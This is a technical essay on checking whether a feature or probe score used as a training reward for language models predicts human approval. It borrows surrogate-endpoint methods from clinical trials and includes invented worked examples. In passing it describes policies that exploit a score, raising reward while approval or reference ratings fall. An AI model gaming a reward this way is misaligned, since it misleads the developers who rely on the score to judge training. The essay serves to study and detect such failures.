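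Buyse and Molenberghs point out that S is a surrogate for T only with respect to a specific treatment Z, unless S and T are really the same measurement. A weaker penalty, a different algorithm or ten times as many training steps is a new Z, so the score may fail the conditions under it even if it met them before.

Meeting the fourth condition also doesn't guarantee that a change in the score brings a change in approval. Buyse and Molenberghs show that the conditions match Prentice's definition only when the surrogate has two possible values. In their counterexample, the surrogate has three values, and the true endpoint occurs in 20% of patients with the lowest, 50% of those with the middle and 80% of those with the highest, whichever treatment they receive. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle, changing the shares at the three values from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%,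 but the endpoint still occurs in 56% of patients in both groups. Training could likewise change the score without changing overall approval by making some replies much better and others much worse.

### An example in which the score rises and approval falls

Suppose a score reflects how fully a reply explains itself. Training adds explanations to replies on simple questions, where people don't care about them, but drops them from replies on hard questions, where people do. These numbers are invented:

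| Prompts | Score before | Score after | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions (70%) | Low | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard questions (30%) | High | Low | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The share of outputs with a high score rises from 30% to 70%. High-scoring outputs also get more approval than low-scoring ones, both before training (0.9 and 0.5) and after it (0.5 and 0.4). A developer who looked only at these facts would conclude that the run had worked. But average approval has fallen:

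before: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

after: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

This is the surrogate paradox. Prentice's fourth condition exposes it, because sorting the same outputs by score instead of by prompt gives very different approval for the two models:

| Output's score | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the condition held, the two numbers in each row would be equal. With 100 judged outputs from each model, the gap of 0.4 among high-scoring outputs would be about five times its standard error, but the gap of 0.1 among low-scoring outputs would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer would need roughly 900 judged outputs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap.

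### How to run the comparison

In the simplest version of the test, each model writes one reply to each of several hundred prompts. The developer scores all the replies with the same frozen copy. Raters then judge each reply separately, in random order, without knowing its score or which model wrote it. The developer then groups the replies by score and compares raters' approval of the two models' replies within each group.

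This version can raise a false alarm, because replies with the same score may answer very different prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, people approve of 60% of low-scoring replies and 90% of high-scoring ones. On hard prompts, the figures are 20% and 50%. Before training, all replies to easy prompts score high and all replies to hard prompts score low. After training, all replies score high. Overall approval rises from 55% to 70%, as the score predicts for each kind of prompt. But approval of high-scoring replies falls from 90% to 70%, because half of them now answer hard prompts.

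A developer can avoid this by comparing replies to the same prompt. The starting and trained models each write many replies, the developer pairs replies from the two models with nearly equal scores, and a rater chooses between them. If the score accounts for the effect of training, each model should win half the time. If the trained model usually scores higher, few of the starting model's replies will match, but the developer can have it write hundreds more and keep the ones that score high enough. Selecting replies by score alone doesn't bias the test, because it compares replies with nearly equal scores. The extra replies add little expense because a rater judges only the matched pairs.

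If the sample is small, a result close to 50% isn't enough to show that the score accounts for the effect of training. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon alfa in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines after a year. The drug nearly doubled the odds of both. After adjustment for the six-month result, the odds of the true endpoint were still 1.44 times as high with the drug, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The trial may just have been too small to detect an effect. Buyse and Molenberghs note that the fourth condition can be used to reject a poor surrogate, but that failing to reject a surrogate doesn't validate it.

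A better approach is to choose in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and to require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points. With 2,400 pairs, it is about 2 points, so an observed win rate of 50% would rule out a difference of 3 points in either direction.

The checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". The criteria should be more useful for language models than for drugs, because a developer can generate as many outputs as the test needs and people can judge them in days instead of years.

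### Why a score can pass and approval still fall

In theory, the score should pass the comparison within prompts when it comes from a frozen copy and is the only reward. The ideal optimized policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each reply by exp(r/τ) and then rescales. Two replies to the same prompt with the same score get the same multiplier. So among replies to that prompt with any given score, the optimized policy produces the same mix as the starting model, and approval at that score can't change. The same is true if the developer picks the highest-scoring of several replies. A failed test would therefore indicate that real training had changed something besides how often each score occurs.

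But a score can pass this test perfectly while approval falls. Take a single prompt with three possible scores, and let τ be about 0.43, so that each extra point makes a reply ten times as likely:

| Score | Approval | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5% | 50% |

Approval at each score is the same before and after training, so Prentice's fourth condition holds. But average approval falls from 0.525 to 0.435, because training moves most of the low-scoring replies past the score at which approval peaks. The score and approval are still positively correlated in the starting model's outputs, because so few of those replies score 2.

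Three conditions together are enough to rule out a fall in average approval:

- Among the trained model's outputs, approval never falls as the score rises.
- Training shifts the scores upward, so that the share of outputs above any given score is at least as large as before.
- At every score, people approve of the trained model's outputs at least as often as the starting model's.

*Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (Parast, Cai and Tian, 2016) gives a version of these conditions for trials that measure survival. For approval, the reasoning is that if approval rises with the score, shifting the scores upward can't lower average approval. If the trained model's outputs also get at least as much approval as the starting model's at each score, then training can't lower average approval.

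The third condition is more practical than Prentice's because it allows training to improve outputs in ways the score doesn't reflect. A developer would welcome such improvements, but Prentice's condition treats them as a failure. The example with simple and hard questions violates only the third condition, and the example with three scores violates only the first.

### A check that needs fewer judgments

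Comparing approval at every score takes many judgments. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a cheaper check for scores that a language model assigns to other models' outputs. They use a small set of trusted labels on the original model's outputs to learn a function f that converts a score into a predicted label. For each new model, they label another small sample and test whether the predictions are right on average:

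mean residual = average of (actual label − predicted label)

In the example with simple and hard questions, f predicts 0.9 for a high score and 0.5 for a low one. For the trained model, it predicts average approval of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Actual approval is 0.47, so the mean residual is −0.31. About 200 judged outputs would give a margin of error of at most 7 points, easily small enough to detect this 31-point gap.

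Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The predictions held up for a near copy of the original model, a premium model and a model with a different prompt. They failed for a model that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful, where the mean residual also happened to be −0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check works for human approval. Also, none of these models had been trained to raise the score, and a policy that exploits a score may be harder to catch than one that is openly unhelpful.

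The check is weaker than Prentice's condition because errors can cancel out. If people like the trained model's high-scoring outputs less than predicted and its low-scoring outputs more, the mean residual may be zero. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest dividing outputs into ten groups by score and checking each group when the stakes justify it. Still, if the mean residual is zero, the prediction of average approval for this model is correct, which may be all a developer needs.

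If the check fails, the developer can sometimes repair the score by adding another measurement. Landesberg and Narayan include the length of the reply in f, because language models that act as judges often favor long replies regardless of quality. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that Prentice's condition is more plausible for several relevant measurements together than for one. A developer could keep several autoencoder features separate instead of combining them into one number, and test whether approval depends on the model when they are all equal. Replies that match on many features are much harder to find, so the developer would usually need a statistical model instead of direct matching.

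### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates account for the whole effect of a treatment, so it seems natural to estimate how much of the effect they do account for. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, examined whether adjusting for a surrogate reduces the treatment's effect to zero. The resulting measure is the *proportion explained*:

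PE = (β − β_S) / β = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the effect of training on approval, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the score. If training raises approval by 10 points overall but by only 3 points among outputs with equal scores, the proportion explained is 0.7. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of its confidence interval to exceed a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In practice, the interval is usually too wide for this. In the interferon trial, the surrogate explained 45% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that even with ten times as many patients, the interval would run from 22% to 75%. The estimate divides by β, the effect on the true endpoint, so it becomes unstable when β is small or uncertain. Researchers who could measure β precisely would have little need for a surrogate. A developer can collect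 judgments more easily than a trial can recruit patients, but the estimate will still be useless if the training run barely changes approval.

The proportion explained also isn't a true proportion, because it can be negative or greater than one. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reports values including 1.34 in ovarian cancer trials, −0.94 in schizophrenia trials, and 0.51 in colorectal cancer trials, the last with an interval from −4.97 to 5.99.

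In a linear model, it is easy to see how this happens. Write α for the effect of training on the score, and γ for how much approval rises with each point of score among outputs from the same model. Adjusting for the score then subtracts γα from the effect of training, so:

β_S = β − γα

PE = γα / β

In the example with simple and hard questions, if a low score is coded as 0 and a high score as 1, then α = 0.4 and β = −0.15. The difference in approval between high and low scores is 0.4 before training and 0.1 after it, and the regression averages these to γ = 0.25 when there are equal numbers of outputs from both models. The proportion explained is 0.25 × 0.4 / (−0.15) = −0.67, which makes no sense as a share of the fall in approval. It is negative because the regression would predict a gain of 0.10 from the rise in the score, but approval fell by 0.15.

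Parast and colleagues define the proportion without assuming a linear model. They ask how large the treatment effect would be if both groups had the same distribution of surrogate values. The answer depends on which distribution is used. In the example, the effect would be −0.27 with the starting model's distribution of scores and −1.07 with the trained model's. Parast and colleagues consider the placebo group the natural reference when there is one, and the equivalent in training is the starting model.

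Buyse and Molenberghs argue for reporting two quantities separately. The first is the *relative effect*, β / α, which is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. The second is the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint among people on the same treatment. In the example, the relative effect is −0.375 and the association is positive. The paradox is easy to see from these opposite signs but hard to see from the proportion explained, which combines both quantities into one number. However, we can't tell from the relative effect in one training run whether it will be the same in the next. That requires a trial-level association.

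### Comparing the same prompt under both models

Prentice's test groups outputs by the score they actually received, so it can end up comparing different kinds of prompt. In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping cases by the surrogate values they would have under *both* treatments. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains the idea for a trial with two groups. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, but researchers see only one.

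A surrogate that meets Frangakis and Rubin's standard is a *principal surrogate*. The main requirement is *causal necessity*, which means the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it also affects the surrogate. As *Hard, harder, hardest* describes, if a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the true endpoint among people whose surrogate would be the same under either treatment, and some effect among people whose surrogate would change.

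The main difficulty in medicine is that nobody knows which patients belong in which group. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomized trials would not reveal how treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individual patients. This problem is largely absent with language models, because both models can answer the same prompt. Replies vary between samples, so the developer should average the scores of several replies to each prompt. The developer can then sort prompts by whether the score rose, fell or stayed about the same, and ask people to compare the two models' replies in each group. If the score accounts for the effect of training, each model should win about half the time in the group where the score stayed about the same.

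In the example with simple and hard questions, the score changes on every prompt, so causal necessity holds only because there are no prompts on which it could be violated. A developer who reported that the score had passed would be badly wrong, and looking at the other two groups would show why immediately. The score rises on 70% of prompts without making people any happier, and it falls on the other 30%, where approval drops by 50 points.

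Looking at groups of prompts also helps guard against a score that matches the average effect by accident. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, researchers can rescale any single measurement that the treatment affects so that its average change equals the change in the outcome. In the example, multiplying the score by −0.375 gives the correct average fall of 0.15. But the rescaled score predicts a loss on simple questions, where there is none, and a gain on hard questions, where the loss is severe. Margueritte and colleagues instead choose surrogates by how closely the effect on the surrogate matches the effect on the outcome in each context.

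A treatment can improve the average outcome while harming many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case with a surrogate and an outcome that are each either good or bad. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. Prentice's condition holds exactly, because 50% of people with the bad surrogate value and 75% of those with the good one have good outcomes, whichever treatment they get. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but it does so by improving the outcome for 26.5% of people and worsening it for 23.5%.

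Researchers can't tell from a trial which people the treatment harmed, but a developer can estimate which prompts get worse replies after training by asking several people to compare the original and trained models' replies to each prompt. If the trained model's replies are clearly worse on a quarter of prompts, a small gain in average approval may not justify the training.

### Where the paradox comes from

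The surrogate paradox occurs when, on average, a treatment raises the surrogate and raising the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The statisticians Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia defined it this way in 2007, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives the same definition. Ma and colleagues explain that Chen, Geng and Jia showed the paradox can happen even if a surrogate meets Prentice's condition or is a principal surrogate. It can also happen when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

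This is consistent with the three conditions that rule out a fall in approval, because those conditions describe how approval varies with the score in the data, not the effect of raising the score. When something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, the observed relationship and the causal effect can even have opposite signs. Developers of feature scores rely on the observed relationship, so they can check the conditions directly from judged outputs.

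The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has traced the paradox to three causes. They call for different remedies, so it is worth finding out which one is responsible.

The first possibility is that training also affects approval in a way the score doesn't capture, such as by making replies longer, which people dislike. People would then prefer the starting model's replies to the trained model's even when the scores are equal. If length is the cause, matching replies on length as well as score should remove the gap, and penalizing length might solve the problem.

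The second possibility is that the score and approval have a common cause. In the earlier model where care raises both and every variance is 1, a starting-model output that scores m gets average approval of m/2. If training raises every score by 2 without adding any care, a trained output that scores m would have scored m − 2 before, so its average approval is m/2 − 1, which is 1 lower than for a starting-model output with the same score. Average approval across all outputs stays the same, so this is only a useless intervention, but even a small harm from another source would turn it into the paradox.

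Margueritte and colleagues warn that common causes are a general problem for surrogates built by predicting the outcome from other measurements, which is how developers build probes. Predicting approval more accurately doesn't help, since the best predictor will use every available sign of a careful reply, including signs that a policy can produce in a careless reply.

The remaining cause is that training can raise the score on different questions from those where a higher score improves approval. For example, explanations help on hard questions, but training adds them to simple ones. Within each kind of question, the change in the score fully accounts for the change in approval, so matching replies within a kind would not reveal the problem. The ideal optimized policy would never lower the average score on any prompt, but real training adjusts one network that handles all prompts, so raising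 the score on common prompts can lower it on rarer ones. The remedy is to measure effects separately for each kind of prompt, and perhaps to give the most important kinds more weight in training.

### What steering and ablation add

Comparing outputs with equal scores differs from holding the score fixed by experiment. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes this point about Prentice's fourth condition, which ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers can rarely set a patient's biomarker to a chosen value without affecting anything else, but they can at least intervene on a language model's feature. They can steer the model along the feature's direction or *ablate* the feature, which means removing it from the activations while the model writes.

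These experiments can show that a feature affects the text. Suppose a feature represents advice to check a recent source. If steering with it adds that advice to nearly every reply, and ablating it makes the advice disappear, that is strong evidence that the feature controls the advice, and much better than a correlation. But it doesn't show that people want the advice, since a feature for insults might pass the same test just as clearly.

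Raters read the text, not the activations, so the score doesn't cause approval. Landesberg and Narayan describe a judge's score and the true label as parallel measurements of the same response, and this applies to feature scores too. Steering changes the text, which then changes both the score and approval. It is therefore best to treat steering as another intervention that, like training, needs human judgments.

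The developer also has to be careful about where the score comes from. If a linear probe computes its score as w · z, adding a steering direction v to the activations z gives:

w · (z + v) = w · z + w · v

Steering raises the score by w · v even if the model writes exactly the same words. To find out whether the text has also changed in a way that raises the score, the developer has to run it through a frozen copy of the model without steering.

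With these precautions, steering can help to separate a useful feature from one that merely accompanies good replies. Raters compare replies from a model steered along the feature with replies from the same model steered along a random direction of the same size, without knowing which is which. The random direction is needed because steering in any direction can make the writing worse. Suppose that among ordinary replies to the same prompt, one extra point of score goes with 10 more points of approval. If steering raises the score by one point but approval by only 2, most of the original relationship probably comes from other qualities of good replies.

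Ablation can help a developer find out how a training run harmed approval. Suppose the trained model wins only 45% of comparisons with the starting model. The developer removes the rewarded feature from both models and repeats the comparison. If the trained model still wins 45%, the harm probably came from something else, such as longer replies. If it now wins 50%, the feature was probably involved. Neither result is conclusive, because a network may use the same feature for several purposes, and removing it can damage replies in ways unrelated to training.

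A poor steering result is stronger evidence against a feature than a good result is for it. Steering pushes the activations in one direction that the researcher chooses, whereas training reinforces any change in the text that raises the score, and the two arithmetic policies found different changes that did so. People might well like what a feature adds when a researcher turns it up slightly, but dislike what a policy writes after thousands of updates toward the same score.

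## Comparing score and approval across many training runs

A developer who predicts approval in the next training run from a single earlier run has to assume that approval always changes in proportion to the score. Molenberghs objects that this amounts to drawing a line through the origin and one data point. Medical statisticians check the assumption by comparing many trials, and a developer can do the same with many training runs.

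### Trial-level R-squared

The usual method, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed, has two stages. For each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its effect on the true endpoint, β_i. They then fit a line through the trials:

β_i = λ_0 + λ_1 · α_i + e_i

The *trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in β_i that the line accounts for:

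R²_trial = 1 − Var(e_i) / Var(β_i)

The full model estimates both stages together, so that chance error in small trials doesn't pass for a real difference between treatments.

Even with unlimited data, the prediction error for a new training run still has a variance of (1 − R²_trial) · Var(β_i). Suppose the effect on approval varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If R²_trial is 0.94, 95% of predictions fall within about 2.4 points of the true effect. If it is 0.38, the margin is 7.7 points, which is not much better than guessing the average.

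Both values come from medicine. In advanced ovarian cancer, Molenberghs reports an R² of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) for progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival. The weak value comes from the interferon trial in macular degeneration, where researchers treated the centres as separate trials. R² was 0.38 (0.15 to 0.61) for vision loss at six months as a surrogate for vision loss at one year. It was 0.69 when they used visual acuity instead of a yes-or-no measure of loss, so the result depends partly on how the outcome is measured. In colorectal cancer, estimates range from 0.54 to 0.88 depending on the data and the statistical model, and one confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

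The US Food and Drug Administration requires a meta-analysis of this kind to qualify a surrogate for use across drug programs, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Historically, though, the agency rarely held surrogates to a uniform statistical standard. By contrast, IQWiG, Germany's agency for assessing treatments, accepts a surrogate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) and rejects one if the upper end is no more than 0.7. The ovarian cancer result easily meets the standard for acceptance, and the macular degeneration result falls between acceptance and rejection.

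### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer also needs to know how far the score must rise before they can safely predict a gain in approval. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint. In practice, it is the smallest rise in the score for which the whole 95% prediction interval for the change in approval lies above zero.

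Take an invented example. The score runs from 0 to 100, approval is the win rate against the starting model minus 50 points, and many past runs give this line:

approval gain = −2 + 0.5 × score gain

The −2 means that training costs 2 points of approval if the score doesn't move, perhaps because replies get longer. Individual runs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero when:

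−2 + 0.5 × score gain − 1.96 × 3 = 0

score gain = 15.8

The best guess is that approval will rise if the score rises by more than 4 points, but the developer can predict this with 95% confidence only if the score rises by about 16 points or more.

That calculation treats the line as known exactly. With n runs, the margin around a prediction at a score gain of x is:

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

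Here s is the scatter (3 points), x̄ is the average score gain, and t replaces 1.96 because s is an estimate. With 12 runs, t is 2.23. If the runs raised the score by 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 24 points, the threshold rises from 16 to about 18.

If the 12 runs raised the score by only 1 to 12 points, there is no threshold. No score gain is large enough to predict a gain in approval, because the margin grows faster than the line rises. The developer therefore needs some runs that raise the score a lot, even if those runs look unlikely to produce a good policy.

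R² also depends on this range. With the same line and scatter, it is about 0.61 for the wider set of runs and 0.28 for the narrower one. Twelve runs also give an imprecise estimate of R², since an estimate of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.88. To meet IQWiG's standard with 12 runs, a developer would have to observe an R² of at least 0.92.

### Designing the runs

The closest precedent for such a study is *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines how a policy responds when a developer changes the reward model. The researchers varied how much the reward model favored four features of a reply: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Setting each preference high or low gives 16 combinations. They used eight, chosen by a standard rule that keeps the effect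 of each feature separate from the joint effects of any two. They added a placebo, a retrained reward model with the original preferences, and trained six starting policies against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in total. They wrote down their predictions before the first run.

For a feature score, a developer keeps the reward the same and varies the training conditions. These could be two sets of training prompts, two algorithms, a weak and a strong penalty for leaving the starting model, and a short and a long training time. The same rule selects eight of the 16 combinations. Repeating four of those eight with new random seeds brings the total to 12 runs and gives a rough idea of how much approval varies by chance.

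Each policy then answers the same held-out prompts, and people compare its replies with the starting model's. The score should come from a frozen copy of the model, so that every run is scored the same way.

A run that collapses should stay in the analysis. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions, using 12 different language models as graders. On the hard questions, a grader's agreement with stronger reference models accounts for about 67% of the variation in the trained policies' scores without the grader whose policies collapsed, but only about 7% with it. A developer who discarded the collapsed run as a technical failure would lose the best evidence against the score.

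The human judgments are a large part of the cost. To know a win rate to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs:

(1.96 / 0.03)² × 0.25 ≈ 1,070 comparisons

For 12 runs, that makes about 12,800 pairs to judge, which takes about 430 hours at two minutes each, and more if several raters judge each pair. Each training run may also take hundreds of GPU-hours, based on the figure Wang and colleagues give for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

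Using fewer comparisons per run isn't worth the saving if the number of runs stays the same. In the example, with 1,070 comparisons per run, judging error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and accounts for only a quarter of the variance around the line. With 100 comparisons per run, that standard deviation rises to 5 points, the total scatter grows from 3 points to 5.6, and the threshold from a simple regression rises from 16 points to 26.

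Spreading the same number of comparisons over more runs does help. If k runs get m comparisons each, and v is the real variance between runs, the error variance of the fitted line is proportional to:

(v + 2500/m) / k = v/k + 2500/(m·k)

The second term depends only on the total number of comparisons, so adding runs reduces the first term without requiring more judgments. In the example, 24 runs with 535 comparisons each would cut the error variance by more than a third, as long as they covered the same range of score gains. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a run. For a small model, paying people for their judgments may well cost more than the computing.

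### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A developer could avoid most of this expense if accuracy on single outputs reliably predicted the result of training. Many researchers have tested this by training policies with different reward models. Because these studies vary the score, their correlations are not a trial-level R² for any one score. Most of the studies also used other models instead of people to judge the policies. Still, the evidence is fairly consistent that accuracy helps identify very bad reward models but is much less useful for choosing among decent ones.

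The newest of these studies may explain part of the reason. To a first approximation, Wang and colleagues argue, changing the reward changes any property of the output in proportion to a covariance:

change in quality ≈ κ × Cov(quality, change in reward)

The covariance is between replies to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far training has gone. A developer can estimate the covariance from the starting model's outputs. Over steps 20 to 30, this estimate ranked six altered reward models almost correctly by their effect on quality, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be the same order and −1 the reverse). For the gap between the original reward model's score and quality, the correlation was 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the actual ranking by that gap had largely reversed, and its correlation with the prediction was −0.77. Almost all of the late change was in quality rather than in the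 original reward model's score.

So a test on single outputs can predict the start of training well and still be wrong about the end. This doesn't always happen, and three ordinary replacements for the reward model kept their order through step 200. Wang and colleagues measured quality with two stronger reward models, and the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters.

The same divergence can appear within one run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a reference judge fell from 803 to 502.

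Two of the 12 graders used by Plesner and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, agreed equally well with the reference models on the hard medical questions. Both had an F1 of 0.76 out of 1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed criteria against false alarms. Yet the policy trained with Gemma scored 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen scored 0.08, half of what the model scored before training. The researchers don't know why.

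*CircuitLens* (2026) comes closer to a trial-level comparison because its runs differed in their training data. Across the runs, training reward and later accuracy on mathematics tests had a correlation of −0.18 (R² = 0.03). But each run's reward was measured on its own training problems, so harder problems lowered the reward even if the model learned more from them. Measuring the score on the same held-out prompts for every run avoids this.

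Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result for feature scores in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained linear probes on the activations of four frozen models to predict whether an answer to a science question met a given criterion, then used each probe as the reward to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o supplied the labels and graded the trained policies. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

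| Model supplying the activations | Probe's agreement with GPT-4o (F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate probe trained the worst policy. The 8-billion-parameter model worked better as a reward when it wrote out its verdicts than when it was probed. The policy trained on its written verdicts scored 0.594, even though those verdicts agreed with GPT-4o much less often (0.609) than its probe did. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly the same extreme score to many replies, which left the algorithm few differences to learn from. With four probes and one reported policy for each, the ranking of the policies could partly be luck.

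Still, all four probes improved the policy a great deal. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the best policy's answer to the untrained one's on 72 of 100 questions. This is one of the few cases where people judged a policy trained on an internal score, though the score predicted whether answers met set criteria rather than general approval.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each and repeated every run three times. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in simulated true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Their explanation is that some mistakes help training. In a simple version of their model, the push toward a reply is:

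push = probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a mediocre reply has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, and every other reply has a reward of −1. Training then pushes the policy toward the mediocre reply about 90 times as strongly as toward the best one, and the policy may keep giving the mediocre reply for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre reply a low score would lead the policy to the best reply sooner. Shang and colleagues therefore tried an accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors when the worse reply still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

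Older studies report similar results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and the ranking of the policies trained with them, and at most 0.14 for two other benchmarks. In *R-Align*, two reward models had similar accuracy, but one steadily improved the policy while the other made it collapse, even though reward rose in both runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily give a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The smallest reward model in that study, with 7 billion parameters, mostly taught the policy to write longer answers.

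### Choosing a proxy from past online experiments

Technology companies face the same problem on a larger scale. They run thousands of product experiments, but the outcome they care about, such as whether customers stay for a year, is too slow and noisy to decide most of them. They instead use a quicker measurement, called a proxy metric, which they choose by comparing effects across past experiments.

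Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method at Google and tried it on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects. Suppose proxy A has a ρ of 0.9 and a noise variance three times the variance of its true effects, while proxy B has a ρ of 0.6 and a noise variance 0.2 times the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.45 and B's is 0.55, so B is better. With ten times as many users, the noise variances shrink by a factor of ten, and A is better, with a quality of 0.79 compared with 0.59 for B. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes the same trade-off between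 sensitivity and correlation.

This trade-off nearly disappears for a feature score. A developer can score a hundred thousand replies for very little money, so noise in the score is negligible and only ρ matters.

Noise in the human judgments can still mislead. If a developer measures the score and approval on the same replies, a lucky sample raises both, and the two effects seem to agree more than they do. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) uses 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando to show how large this error can be. The standard way of ranking proxies seemed to earn a reward of 0.562 when the same customers supplied both the decision and the estimate of its payoff, but earned 0.249 when separate customers supplied each. A developer can avoid this error with almost no extra effort by computing the score effect on one set of prompts and collecting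 the human comparisons on another.

However, Provenzano found that removing shared error can make it harder to rank candidates. Suppose the true covariance with the long-term outcome is 1.0 for one proxy and 0.8 for another, and shared error adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. An exact correction shrinks the observed gap from 0.8 to 0.2, so ranking the two correctly just as often takes 16 times as many experiments. The correction hurts here because the better proxy also has the larger shared error. Zalando's data had the same pattern. Shared error mostly reflects how closely two measurements correlate among individual customers, and across the candidates it had a rank correlation of 0.65 with agreement between effects.

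This is more favorable to individual-level tests than most results from language models. But the proxies at Zalando measured product changes that people had designed, and no algorithm was searching for ways to raise the proxies.

A large archive may also contain less information than its size suggests. Provenzano estimates the effective number of experiments from each one's distance d from the average proxy effect:

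effective number = (Σd²)² / Σd⁴

For the typical candidate, the 262 experiments had an effective sample size of about ten, largely because two of them dominated. In the earlier example, 12 runs with evenly spaced score gains have an effective sample size of about 7. If 11 runs raised the score by 5 points and one raised it by 40, the effective sample size would be little more than one, and the fitted line would mostly reflect the 40-point run.

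A simpler use of past experiments is to count each metric's mistakes. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes measuring how often a metric misses a real effect, shows one that isn't there, or moves in the wrong direction. Mistakes in direction matter most for training, and a developer can report them alongside R², for example by stating that approval fell in three of the 12 runs where the score rose.

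After validation, the developer can combine the score with human judgment. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes a Netflix method for combining a proxy with a noisy measurement of the true outcome. Suppose the line predicts an approval gain of 6 points for a new run, give or take 3, and 100 human comparisons show a gain of 2, give or take 5. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 4.9 points, give or take 2.6. This assumes that the new run belongs to the same population as the old ones.

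### When the relationship fails for a new kind of training

Tripuraneni and colleagues make that assumption when they treat all experiments as draws from one population, and they call it a strong assumption that will not suit every application. It was reasonable for one company's product tests, but it would have been a poor assumption for torcetrapib, the first drug of its class to reach a large outcome trial, because earlier trials of other cholesterol drugs could not have revealed its toxicity.

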